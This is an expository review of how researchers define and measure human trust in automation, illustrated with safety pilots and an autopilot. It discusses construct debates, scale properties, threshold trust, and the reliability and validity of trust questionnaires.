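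The list is still useful to him afterwards. If his formula works on calm days and fails in gusts, he can use the list to identify the missing input, but not to work out how large the correction should be.

Poornikoo's thesis on supervising autonomous ships from shore control centres concludes that simulation is a viable way to handle more of the complexity. Real experiments in this setting can be dangerous, expensive or impractical. A simulation can include many causes at once and show how their effects develop over hours. But it will produce precise numbers even if its assumptions are wrong, so someone still has to compare its output with the trust of real operators.

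### Is trust a scientific construct at all?

Some researchers have a more basic objection to the project, which concerns its use of constructs. These are quantities, such as intelligence or workload, that researchers infer because they can't observe them directly. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human factors was prone to using "folk models", everyday explanations in scientific language. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking a machine that usually works.

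Dekker and Hollnagel first objected that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specifics that researchers can measure. Suppose a crew misses an autopilot failure and an investigator blames complacency. If the only sign of complacency is the missed failure, the investigator has renamed the miss without explaining it. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that no observation could show folk models to be wrong, and that people easily stretch these models to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted the field to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of people's performance.

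In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the constructs of mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them) against this paper and an earlier one by Dekker and Woods. They described a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, with help from computational models. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance and rejected the charge that they are unfalsifiable.

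The reply about falsifiability seems right for some uses of trust and wrong for others. An experiment could easily contradict the claim that a pilot's trust falls by at least 0.1 after a failed landing, but no experiment could contradict the claim that experience makes pilots both more trusting and more demanding by unknown amounts. Since both claims use the same construct, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular claim is falsifiable than whether trust is.

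*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (De Winter, 2014) connected the dispute to an older one about whether sensations can be measured. In the 1930s a British committee of physicists and psychologists took up the question, directly targeting a loudness scale by the American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, held that measurement requires a meaningful kind of addition. Two one-kilogram weights together balance a two-kilogram weight, but nobody knows how to add two sensations in that way. The committee concluded in 1940 that psychological attributes are not quantities. Stevens answered that assigning numbers by a consistent rule is measurement.

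De Winter suggested resolving the debate with a distinction from the measurement theorist David Hand. Some measurements, such as length, mostly represent a relationship in the world. Others are mostly operational: the measuring procedure defines the quantity, and the numbers are useful if they help predict something. De Winter placed workload and situation awareness near the operational end.

Trust is surely also a quantity defined by how it is measured. We can't add two pilots' trust scores of 0.35 to get 0.70, but a pilot's answer to a fixed question at a fixed moment may still predict what she does next. A different question, or a measure of her heart rate, defines a different quantity until someone shows that the two measures agree.

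Ten years later, de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, revived the criticism more harshly. They argued that the discipline was losing credibility, partly because its constructs were inconsistent and predicted little. Their most detailed example was workload, which textbooks and articles distinguish from a task's demands and a person's effort and performance. Yet the most popular workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has people rate those same things. Questionnaires, reaction times and bodily signals meant to measure workload also correlate only weakly with each other.

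De Winter and Eisma accept asking people how demanding they find a task, but they object when researchers treat the answers as evidence of a psychological entity that causes behaviour. The constructs they name are human error, complacency, workload and situation awareness. They do not name trust, though the same objection could apply to it.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, accused them of cherry-picking and wrote that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the original critique. Their main evidence was Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies of situation awareness. In 89% of the studies that used objective measures, these predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46.

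A correlation of 0.46 is respectable, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that situation awareness is an empty label. But √(1 − 0.46²) is about 0.89, so knowing someone's situation awareness reduces the typical error in predicting their performance by only about 11%. The measures contain some information, as Endsley and Sasangohar can fairly say, but not much, as de Winter and Eisma can fairly reply. Neither article gives comparable evidence about trust.

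Much of this dispute does not affect whether anyone can measure trust. De Winter and Eisma also complain that the field has little influence on industry, runs unrealistic experiments and shares too little data, but a field with excellent measures could have the same problems. Overgeneralisation concerns where a model applies, which researchers can find out by testing it on new tasks.

The charge of relabelling applies to measurement when the only evidence that a pilot's trust was low is the takeover that low trust supposedly caused, because then nobody has measured her trust. The curves from the Ribbit flights partly had this problem. A researcher can avoid it by recording trust before the takeover, with a measure that doesn't depend on what the pilot does next.

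There is some evidence that measures of trust agree only weakly with each other, which is at least as serious a problem. Cameron and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem's group in which a robot made strange requests, such as asking volunteers to throw mail in the bin or pour orange juice into a potted plant. Whether people complied was unrelated to how trustworthy they said the robot was. If both are measures of trust, at least one is poor. The result is less alarming if trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, since people might obey a robot out of politeness or curiosity. Even so, a researcher who wants to predict "trust" has to choose whether to predict what people say or what they do.

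Razin and Feigh (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of HAI Trust Questionnaires*, found that trust constructs, models and questionnaires had proliferated, and that some questionnaires had been validated much better than others. Two questionnaire scores labeled "trust" may therefore measure different things.

De Winter and Eisma also think neural networks may come to support people very well as black boxes, without constructs such as trust or any theory of the human. A designer who only wants to predict whether a pilot will press the disengage switch could train a network on height, wind and past takeovers, and leave trust out. That might be the sensible choice for one aircraft doing one job, with plenty of recorded takeovers. To justify measuring trust as well, a researcher would have to show that it improves the network's predictions or allows predictions for a new task that has no recorded takeovers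 yet.

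## Stating exactly what is to be measured

To predict a safety pilot's trust, we first have to choose which quantity to measure. Researchers have proposed at least four: her attitude to the autopilot, her willingness to make herself vulnerable to its actions, how likely she thinks it is to succeed, and how often she leaves it on. We can write each as a number from 0 to 1, and the four numbers can differ widely on a single flight.

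Lee and See relate expecting success (a belief), willingness (an intention) and dependence (a behaviour) through a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this framework, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Lee and See classify trust as an attitude, but the field has never agreed on this. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and sorted the competing concepts into beliefs, intentions and actions.

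### What 0.7 would mean

If trust is an attitude, a value of 0.7 is a position on the scale the researcher used to ask about it, and has no meaning apart from that scale. For example, a pilot has a trust of 0.7 in an autopilot if she marks a line seven-tenths of the way from "no trust" to "complete trust". A bad landing by the autopilot wouldn't show that the number is wrong, because people sometimes trust bad autopilots. Nor would her taking over the controls, because she may have wanted the practice. But we would have good reason to reject the number if she answered 0.4 a minute later when nothing had changed, or if she gave 0.7 to every system she was shown. Defining trust as an attitude excludes the danger she is in, her workload and her confidence in her own flying. Lee and See excluded these factors deliberately, so that researchers wouldn't mistake their effects on behaviour for effects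 of trust.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. To measure this willingness, a researcher might describe ten landings of increasing danger and ask a pilot which ones she would let the autopilot fly. If she chose the first seven, her score would be 0.7. That score would be wrong if she took over on a real approach like the fifth when she was free to leave the autopilot on. The score also doesn't show her reasons, since a bold pilot with a low opinion of the autopilot could get the same score as a timid pilot with a high one.

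Mayer and colleagues also weigh trust against perceived risk, but they include only the dangers that have nothing to do with the trusted party. This rule is useful when measuring a trust threshold. Gusting wind raises the pilot's threshold, while her doubts about how the autopilot handles gusts lower her trust. A researcher who let those doubts raise the threshold too would count them twice.

The definition fits machines a little awkwardly. Mayer and colleagues wrote it for parties that people perceive as acting with volition. They say a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather. Philosophers also disagree about what trust involves beyond reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is mostly about why the trusting person would expect the other to be willing to help. An autopilot isn't willing or unwilling to do anything,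 but a researcher can still ask what risks a pilot would accept in relying on it.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition comes closest to treating trust as an ordinary number. In a passage that Mayer and colleagues quote, he writes that trusting someone means thinking the probability that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. Under this definition, a trust level of 0.7 means that the pilot expects about 70 of 100 landings like this one to succeed.

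If 95 of them succeed, her belief was too low, but the measurement of her belief may have been accurate. To test the measurement, a researcher could let her choose between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if the autopilot's next simulated landing succeeds, and the second if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 60 of them red. Someone who believes the landing has a 0.7 chance of success should bet on the landing, so if she keeps choosing the bag, 0.7 isn't her probability.

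Gambetta's phrase "high enough" also brings in the trust threshold, and it is better to record that separately from the probability.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that a single probability hides the beliefs behind it. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought that talk of trust added nothing to calculations of risk. They accept that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a probability, but argue that what people do depends on why they expect success or failure. Two pilots might both give the autopilot a 0.7 probability of success, but one who thinks its software handles gusts badly would wait for a calmer day, while one who thinks a sensor tends to ice up would ask for de-icing.

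That is a good objection if we want to predict what precautions pilots take. It matters less if we want to predict a level of trust. In that case Williamson's conclusion is useful, because replacing a vague word with a probability gives researchers a clear unit.

If trust is simply dependence, a trust score of 0.7 means that the pilot left the autopilot on in 70% of her landings. The score can be wrong only if the switch log is wrong. This definition excludes her reasons for leaving the autopilot on or turning it off, including any unrelated to the autopilot itself.

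### Three pilots who need different numbers

These differences may look academic, but they change the answer in ordinary situations. The table gives invented but plausible values for three pilots.

| Pilot | Attitude | Willingness | Expected success | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the system but is too busy to fly by hand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Expects success but won't accept the risk | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0 |
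| Trusts it in cruise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| The same pilot in landing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

If trust is measured by dependence, the overloaded pilot gets a perfect score for trust she doesn't have. Mayer and colleagues point out that people may cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. Even if the researcher asks about her willingness to rely on the system, her answer depends on the wording. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale with two questions, "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?" She could honestly answer no to the first and yes to the second. To get the 0.3 in the table, the researcher has to ask what she would do if she had time to fly the aircraft herself.

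Fatigue creates the same problem. *A Survey on Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Shahrdar, Menezes and Nojoumian) describes a simulation in which firefighters distrusted their robots at first, relied on them more as they got tired, and finally let them put out the fire. The survey reports that trust grew along with reliance. But tiredness alone could have increased reliance, so a measure of trust based on reliance would have gone up whether or not trust did.

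The cautious pilot may be reasonable. If she expects the autopilot to succeed in 98% of landings and herself to succeed in 99.5%, she expects it to fail four times as often as she would. To predict the takeover, we would need to know how confident she is in her own flying and roughly how serious a failure would be, as well as how reliable she expects the autopilot to be.

The selective pilot is a problem for every definition if the researcher asks only about "the autopilot". Averaging her attitudes toward cruising and landing gives 0.6, which describes neither. If she lets the system cruise for two hours and then spends five minutes landing by hand, she has depended on it 96% of the time, and the record suggests great trust. Marsh makes the same point in *Can We See It?* when he says his partner would trust him to cook saag paneer but not to operate on her brain.

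### Why the steps have to be equal

Even with a clear definition, we need to know what arithmetic the numbers allow. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, whose loudness scale the British committee had attacked, sorted scales in 1946 by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only order, like the places in a race, which show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps, so the difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 20°C and 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so two metres is twice one metre.

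Most trust ratings start out as ordinal. In the *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024), people answered each item from 1, "strongly disagree", to 7, "strongly agree". A 6 shows more agreement than a 5, but the wording guarantees nothing else. Naming the ends of a scale doesn't change this. *TIP* (2023), a model of how trust spreads through teams of people and robots, uses a scale from 0 for no trust at all to 1 for complete trust, and Wang and colleagues used much the same ends for the Ribbit crew.

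Squaring every rating shows the problem. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and keeps the ratings between them in the same order, so the squared numbers fit an ordinal scale as well as the originals do.

| Event | Original ratings | Squared ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises after a success | 0.2 to 0.4, a gain of 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.16, a gain of 0.12 |
| Trust falls after a failure | 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 0.20 | 0.81 to 0.49, a loss of 0.32 |

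In the original ratings, one failure cancels one success, but in the squared ratings a failure counts for almost three times as much as a success. Someone who knows only the order of the ratings can't tell which is right.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) used data from 51 people to fit a model in which trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Such a difference may well be real, but fitting this kind of model to ratings with uneven steps could also produce a difference that comes from the scale.

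Multiplication can require a true zero as well. For example, if a failure halves trust, trust of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 falls to 0.3. If we stretch the same scale to run from −1 to +1, the 0.6 becomes 0.2, and half of that is 0.1, which is 0.55 on the original scale. The failure lowers trust by either 0.30 or 0.05 on the original scale, depending on where we put the zero. Weighted averages avoid this problem. If next trust is 90% of present trust plus 10% of the latest performance, both on the same equal-step scale, the prediction is the same wherever we put the zero.

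People also disagree about what zero means on a trust scale. Marsh uses a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means having too little information to judge and negative values mean distrust. He rejects the idea that distrust is just the lower half of trust. A pilot who knows nothing about an autopilot would score 0, and one who expects it to harm her would score below 0. On a scale that starts at "no trust", both might choose 0.

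One way to avoid these problems is to use fewer levels. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses only two, high and low, and estimates the probability of moving between them. A successful delivery moved a person from low to high trust with a probability of 0.21. The probability that someone who starts at low trust is still there after three successes in a row is therefore 0.79³, or about 49%. These numbers can be multiplied because they are probabilities rather than amounts of trust. The disadvantage is that the model treats everyone with high trust alike.

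### Testing for equal steps

A researcher who wants a finer scale can test whether its steps are equal. One way is to use an item response model, which estimates people's trust and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In the simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the share of people with trust *t* who say yes to a question of difficulty *d* is

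1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *t*))

Suppose that "Would you leave it on in calm air?" has a difficulty of −1 and "Would you leave it on in a gusty crosswind?" has a difficulty of 1. Among pilots with a trust of 0, 73% say yes to calm air and 27% to the crosswind. Among pilots with a trust of 1, the figures are 88% and 50%. On both questions, the odds of a yes (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no) are about 2.7 times as high at a trust of 1 as at a trust of 0.

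The model would fail this test if the more trusting group had 2.7 times the odds on the calm-air question but six times the odds on the crosswind question, because no single step size would fit both. Versions of the model for rating scales can also show whether moving from 5 to 6 takes more trust than moving from 6 to 7.

But "equal" here means equal in effect on the odds, and a different formula could fit the same answers with different steps. So a good fit is evidence for equal steps only if we have some reason to care about odds. The method also requires many more people than the five in the Ribbit study.

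A researcher can use trade-offs to run a test with one pilot. Suppose the pilot is as comfortable with an autopilot that made 80 good landings out of 100 in a 10-knot crosswind as with one that made 90 in a 15-knot crosswind. The researcher then asks how many good landings out of 100 an autopilot would need at 15 knots to make her as comfortable as one with 90 at 10 knots. If she answers 96, the steps from 80 to 90 and from 90 to 96 are equal for her, because each makes up for the same increase in wind.

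The researcher then repeats the exercise with fog. He finds how large a drop in visibility the step from 80 to 90 offsets, then checks whether the step from 90 to 96 offsets the same drop. If she needs 99 instead of 96, the steps that looked equal in wind are unequal in fog, and one number can't represent her trust in both. Her answers will vary somewhat even if her trust doesn't, so he should repeat the questions before drawing that conclusion.

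Expected success has the advantage that its scale has equal steps by definition. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 means ten more good landings in a hundred, as does moving from 0.7 to 0.8, and zero means no good landings. People may still use the scale badly, and the bets are meant to address that.

### A specification for trust in an automatic landing

Expected success seems the best of the four quantities for a model to predict. It has a unit, it doesn't change just because the pilot is too busy to take over, and it keeps her tolerance for risk separate. Its main drawback is that it measures a belief behind the attitude, so it may miss unease that she can't express as odds. A researcher who wants to measure the attitude itself can use the same form with different units and anchor points, but then has to test the steps.

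| What to state | Entry for an automatic landing |
|---|---|
| Quantity | How likely the pilot thinks the autopilot is to complete the landing |
| Whose trust | One named safety pilot, not the crew's average |
| In what system | The autopilot with the software version and sensors fitted that day |
| For which task | From 1,000 feet above the runway down to taxi speed, in daylight, with a crosswind below 10 knots. Success means touching down in the marked zone and staying within 5 metres of the centreline |
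| Over what time | This landing only, with the answer given at 1,000 feet |
| Units | Successes expected in 100 landings like this one, with nobody touching the controls |
| Anchor points | 0 means that all 100 would fail, 50 that half would succeed, and 100 that all would succeed |
| Failed measurement | Repeated answers typically differ by more than 10 when nothing has changed, her bets typically disagree with her answers by more than 10, or her answers are no higher for an autopilot she has seen succeed every time than for one she has seen fail half the time |

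The limits of 10 are judgement calls, and another researcher might choose 5. Setting them before collecting any data matters more than the exact number, because it is easy to excuse a bad measure afterwards by saying that the pilot had an unusual day.

The row for time is included because trust can change within a flight. Temporal specificity is Lee and See's term for how closely a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. A pilot with high temporal specificity might answer 85 at 1,000 feet and 60 a few seconds later when a gust hits. A questionnaire after landing would not separate those two levels of trust.

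If the pilot takes over in a real aircraft, nobody finds out whether the autopilot would have landed safely, so the researcher can't compare the pilot's expectation with the result. In a simulator, the software can finish the landing without the pilot.

### Measuring only whether trust is sufficient

All this work may be unnecessary if the crew only needs enough trust to do the job. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) focuses on whether a team has that much. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option, and the paper uses it to mean reaching the minimum trust a team needs to carry out its mission.

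*From Trust Factors to Trust Predictions* divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Capability is whether a teammate is right for the task, predictability is whether it acts in a way that fits the team's goals and the situation, and integrity is whether it acts to support the team and its principles. The paper aims for terms that robots could also use to judge people, which rules out most questionnaires.

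Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, add that the minimum changes during a mission, and that a team can either raise trust or lower the minimum. Say the pilot's expected success for a landing is 70 and she needs 80. If she takes the throttle and leaves the steering to the autopilot, she might need only 60. The landing can then go ahead even though her trust in the autopilot hasn't changed, which a prediction based on trust alone would miss.

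The best argument for this approach is that the steps on the trust scale don't have to be even, because we only need to know whether trust is above or below the minimum. The researcher can also concentrate on pilots whose trust is close to the minimum. If the minimum is 80, it makes no difference whether someone is at 90 or 95.

Combining the parts of trust brings back some of the difficulty. Hunt and colleagues' working hypothesis is that a team's trust is limited by its weakest component. Finding that component requires comparing trust across teammates. Suppose one pilot rates their trust in the autopilot at 0.6 and another rates hers at 0.7. If the second pilot's scale has uneven steps, and squaring her answers would put them on the first pilot's scale, her 0.7 becomes 0.49, so her trust is the lower of the two. Setting a separate minimum for each person would avoid the comparison.

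A minimum also doesn't prevent overtrust. A pilot who expects 95 successes from an autopilot that achieves 50 easily meets the minimum, yet she is the most likely to stop watching it. Webb and Hunt recognise this danger and include lowering trust when a robot is poorly suited to its task. But a team needs a maximum as well as a minimum to know when to lower trust, and the maximum depends on how trustworthy the robot is.

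Someone also has to set the minimum level of trust without looking at the outcome. If "enough trust" means whatever trust the crew had when the mission went well, every success will seem to confirm that the crew had enough. Both papers propose frameworks, but neither gives a tested procedure for finding the minimum.

Forecasting trust requires knowing how far it is above the minimum, and a pass shows only that the minimum was met. Suppose two pilots both need a trust level of 80, one is at 95 and the other at 81, and each rough landing lowers trust by 5. The pilot at 81 will fall below the minimum after one rough landing, and the pilot at 95 after four. A record of passes would not show this difference until the first takeover. Researchers who measure the level can still work out later who passed.

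## Measuring trust by asking people

The simplest way to find out how much a pilot trusts an autopilot is to ask her. Razin and Feigh reviewed 173 experiments on trust in machines and identified 62 questionnaires, yet in a third of the experiments researchers wrote their own. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that such custom questions were more common than any other measure of trust, including measures of behaviour. Results are hard to compare because researchers ask different questions.

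### The main questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". To get a single score, the researcher reverses the distrust answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve. An average of 5 means the person leans towards the trusting statements, but it doesn't correspond to any number of successful landings.

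Jian's team built their questionnaire from words, not from a theory of trust. They cut a list of 176 words to 30, grouped these using the judgements of 30 students, and turned the groups into statements. Razin and Feigh point out that the team kept words with a strong emotional charge and dropped neutral ones such as "competence" and "predictability". The questionnaire therefore has few statements about ability, even when people use it to study how far pilots trust an autopilot's flying.

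Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) has 40 items, which she selected from 172 candidates with the help of experts and several rounds of testing. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will fit each description, and the score is the average of their estimates. This score is close to the "expected success" of the previous section, but the descriptions also cover matters such as communication, so one average can combine very different opinions. Schaefer also made a 14-item short form, which Kohn and colleagues consider more suitable for automation that has no robot body.

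Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has 16 items about a robot's performance and moral qualities. People can skip any item they think doesn't apply. This makes sense for an autopilot, which is hard to rate for sincerity, but if two pilots skip different items, their average scores are based on different sets of items.

Many researchers measure trust with a single question. In their pasteurisation experiments, Lee and Moray asked volunteers how much they trusted the automatic controller of the steam pump, and Muir and Moray later used a 100-point scale. Desai made the question simpler still, asking people only whether their trust had gone up, stayed the same or gone down since their last answer.

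### Whether the answers are consistent

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from noise. Most researchers estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*. If all the items vary equally, the formula is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an average correlation of 0.5 between items, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and twelve give 0.92. The longer questionnaire is more reliable, even though its items are no better, because random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out.

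Including statements that mean nearly the same thing also raises alpha. Someone who agrees that a system is "reliable" will probably agree that it is "dependable", so the second statement adds little information. Razin and Feigh recommend an average correlation between statements of 0.15 to 0.50, and treat an alpha above 0.90 or 0.95 as a sign of redundancy.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the Jian questionnaire on 1,485 people and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust statements and 0.88 for the five distrust statements. These alphas correspond to average correlations between statements of about 0.69 and 0.59. The answers are very consistent, but partly because the statements overlap.

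Alpha comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether a pilot would give the same answer again if her trust hadn't changed. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between two ratings of the same state, measures this. It is awkward to measure because her trust may change if the researcher waits a month, but she may remember her first answer if he waits only a minute. Asking twice during a quiet stretch of cruise, with another task in between, is a reasonable compromise.

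### Whether the answers measure trust

Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire about cockpit colours could be perfectly reliable but would not be a valid measure of trust.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this by showing each participant two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot gave answers such as that the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one.

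The questionnaire clearly responds to large differences, but it may miss small ones. A researcher who wants to predict trust after one rough landing needs a measure that can detect small changes. Kohn and colleagues cite a finding by Schaefer that the Jian questionnaire is less sensitive than other measures.

Researchers also commonly test whether two measures agree. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset on trust and comfort in automated vehicles, people gave high trust ratings during drives and, on average, mildly agreed afterwards with statements that they trusted the system. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two measures can both have high averages and still rank passengers' trust completely differently. Researchers also need the correlation between the measures.

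A questionnaire can also lose its validity when researchers edit it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications use edited questionnaires. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of explanations for AI models, participants rated ten items adapted from a questionnaire by Körber. One item was that explanations make it easier to decide when to trust the system and when not to. Participants could strongly agree because the explanations had convinced them that the system was bad, so counting this item towards trust would raise their scores even though they had lost trust in the system.

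### Whether the same score means the same trust

Suppose a new pilot and a veteran trust an autopilot equally. The new pilot compares it with her car's cruise control and rates its dependability 6, while the veteran compares it with an airliner's autopilot and rates it 4. If new pilots and veterans generally differ like this, the question lacks measurement invariance, the property that people with the same trust give the same answers regardless of their group, the system or the time.

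Invariance over time matters most for predicting trust, because newcomers gain experience. If the newcomer's standards rise while her trust stays the same, her rating falls from 6 to 4, and a researcher who fits a model to her ratings will conclude that experience lowers trust.

To test for invariance, researchers check whether the same items go together in both groups, whether a given rise in trust changes the answer to each item by the same amount in both groups, and whether people with equal trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in. If only the last check fails, researchers can still compare changes in trust between the groups, but not average levels of trust.

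This test can detect when one statement shifts relative to the others, but it can't distinguish a shift in all of them at once from a change in trust. To tell the two apart, the researcher could have pilots rate the same recorded landing every month. If their ratings of the recording fall, their standards have probably risen.

There is little direct evidence on invariance. Scharowski and colleagues pooled the answers from their four videos after finding no substantial differences in how individual items behaved, but they did not report a formal test of invariance. Razin and Feigh graded questionnaires only on reliability and validity.

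The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Jian's students grouped "integrity" with "honour" when they thought about trust between people, but not when they thought about machines. Razin and Feigh suggest that integrity in a machine may mean soundness more than virtue. The published questionnaire still uses the groupings for trust between people. Razin and Feigh also describe a trust questionnaire for experienced online shoppers that other researchers repeated with new users. The answers were still consistent, but the validity was weaker and the links between the parts of trust were different.

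### Wording, order and distrust

Kohn and colleagues report that Gutzwiller's team found a positivity bias in the Jian questionnaire, a tilt towards high trust scores. Wording can raise scores, for example, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

Suppose a pilot adds one point to every answer for this reason. Her seven trust answers go up by 1, and her five distrust answers go down by 1 after reversal, so her average score rises by only 2/12, or about 0.17. If the researcher used only the trust statements, it would rise by a full point. Including distrust statements therefore partly protects the score from this kind of inflation.

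The order of the statements can also lower trust scores. The five distrust statements come first, so people consider whether the system is deceptive before considering whether it is dependable. Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can itself create suspicion. Shuffling the statements spreads this effect across them, but someone tracking one pilot should probably keep the order fixed, so that a constant bias cancels out when they subtract one score from another.

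Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is simply low trust. Jian's team thought it was, because the two correlated at about −0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70. They then used factor analysis to test how well one or two latent variables could reproduce the correlations between answers. RMSEA, a measure of misfit that they wanted to be below 0.06, was 0.157 with one variable and 0.103 with separate variables for trust and distrust. Two variables fit better, though still not well by this measure, and they recommend reporting two scores.

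The split may come from the wording. People sometimes misread or skim past negative statements, and that alone can make those statements cluster together. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports the distinction and that trust and distrust relate differently to emotions. For example, trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, while distrust correlated at only −0.17. This is some evidence for the distinction, but the emotion questionnaire also had separate positive and negative items, so people's habits in answering them could have produced part of the pattern.

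Biermann, Otten and Ziefle (2023), in *Understanding Trust in Automation*, surveyed 90 people and found two dimensions of trust and three of distrust. They analysed the trust and distrust items separately, so they could not have found a dimension that covered both, and their result can't settle whether trust and distrust are separate. Their participants disagreed about whether distrust is the opposite of trust and whether a person can feel both at once.

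Until someone resolves this, keeping two scores seems wise. A single average could hide Marsh's distinction between knowing too little about a system and distrusting it, and the two kinds of pilots might respond very differently to the next good landing.

### What the questionnaires have in common

Razin and Feigh looked closely at 12 influential questionnaires: those by Muir, Jian, Madsen and Gregor, Gefen, Heerink, McKnight, Merritt, Hoffman, Schaefer, Chien and Körber, and one that Eurocontrol developed for air traffic control. Only McKnight's and Körber's were rated "good" for both reliability and validity. Jian's and Schaefer's were good on reliability but limited on validity.

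The questionnaires use very different terms, but Razin and Feigh found ten common factors by matching up items from these and other validated questionnaires. Two of the factors are general trust in the machine and the intention to use it. The table shows how the other eight relate to general trust, based on studies that measured several factors at once.

| Factor | What it covers | Partial correlation with general trust | Studies |
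|---|---|---|---|
| Faith in technology | Attitude to technology in general | 0.25 | 3 |
| Familiarity | Knowledge of this system or its reputation | 0.42 | 1 |
| Situation normality | Resemblance to systems the person knows | 0.33 | 3 |
| Emotional response | Liking and comfort | 0.36 | 1 |
| Shared mental model | Whether person and system seem to understand the task alike | 0.47 | 7 |
| Capability-based trust | Whether it can do the job | 0.47 | 7 |
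| Structural trust | Whether it will follow rules and norms | 0.40 | 5 |
| Affective trust | Whether it supports the person's goals | 0.37 | 8 |

A partial correlation is the correlation left after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Squaring 0.47 gives 22%, so capability-based trust accounts for about 22% of the variance in general trust that the other factors leave unexplained. These percentages can't be added up, because each is a share of a different amount of unexplained variance. Razin and Feigh don't report how much of the variance in trust the factors explain together. They do report that eight factors explained 79% of the variance in people's answers to the Jian questionnaire, but that is not the same as variance in trust.

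Surprisingly, capability is barely ahead of rule-following and shared goals, although experiments with robots mostly concentrate on capability. But this ranking is fragile. Chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies of capability, or between those of affective trust. Of the 29 links between factors that Razin and Feigh examined, 15 come from a single study each. The numbers also come from comparing one set of a person's answers with another, so people who agree with everything would make all of these links look stronger.

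General trust had a partial correlation of 0.55 with the intention to use a system, or 0.63 after a correction for unpublished results. This leaves much of the variation in intention unexplained, and workload, risk and other factors also affect whether a pilot leaves the autopilot on.

### How much of a change is noise

Suppose pilots rate their trust from 0 to 100. The ratings have a standard deviation of 20, and two ratings of the same state correlate at 0.80. After a bumpy landing, one pilot's rating falls from 70 to 65. Does the drop mean she has lost trust?

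The variance of the ratings is 20² = 400. With a reliability of 0.80, real differences between pilots account for 320 of this and noise for 80. Both of her ratings contain noise, so the difference between them has a noise variance of 80 + 80 = 160, and a standard deviation of

√160 ≈ 12.6

If the noise is bell-shaped, two ratings of an unchanged state will differ by 5 points or more about 69% of the time, so the 5-point fall could easily be noise. Her rating would have to change by about 25 points (1.96 × 12.6) to exceed 95% of the differences that noise produces. The same noise limits how accurately any model can predict her next rating.

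Averaging across 25 pilots reduces the noise in the measured change to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so an average fall of 5 points would be just large enough to detect. Such a fall would be evidence that the landing lowered the group's average trust, but it would not identify which pilots lost trust.

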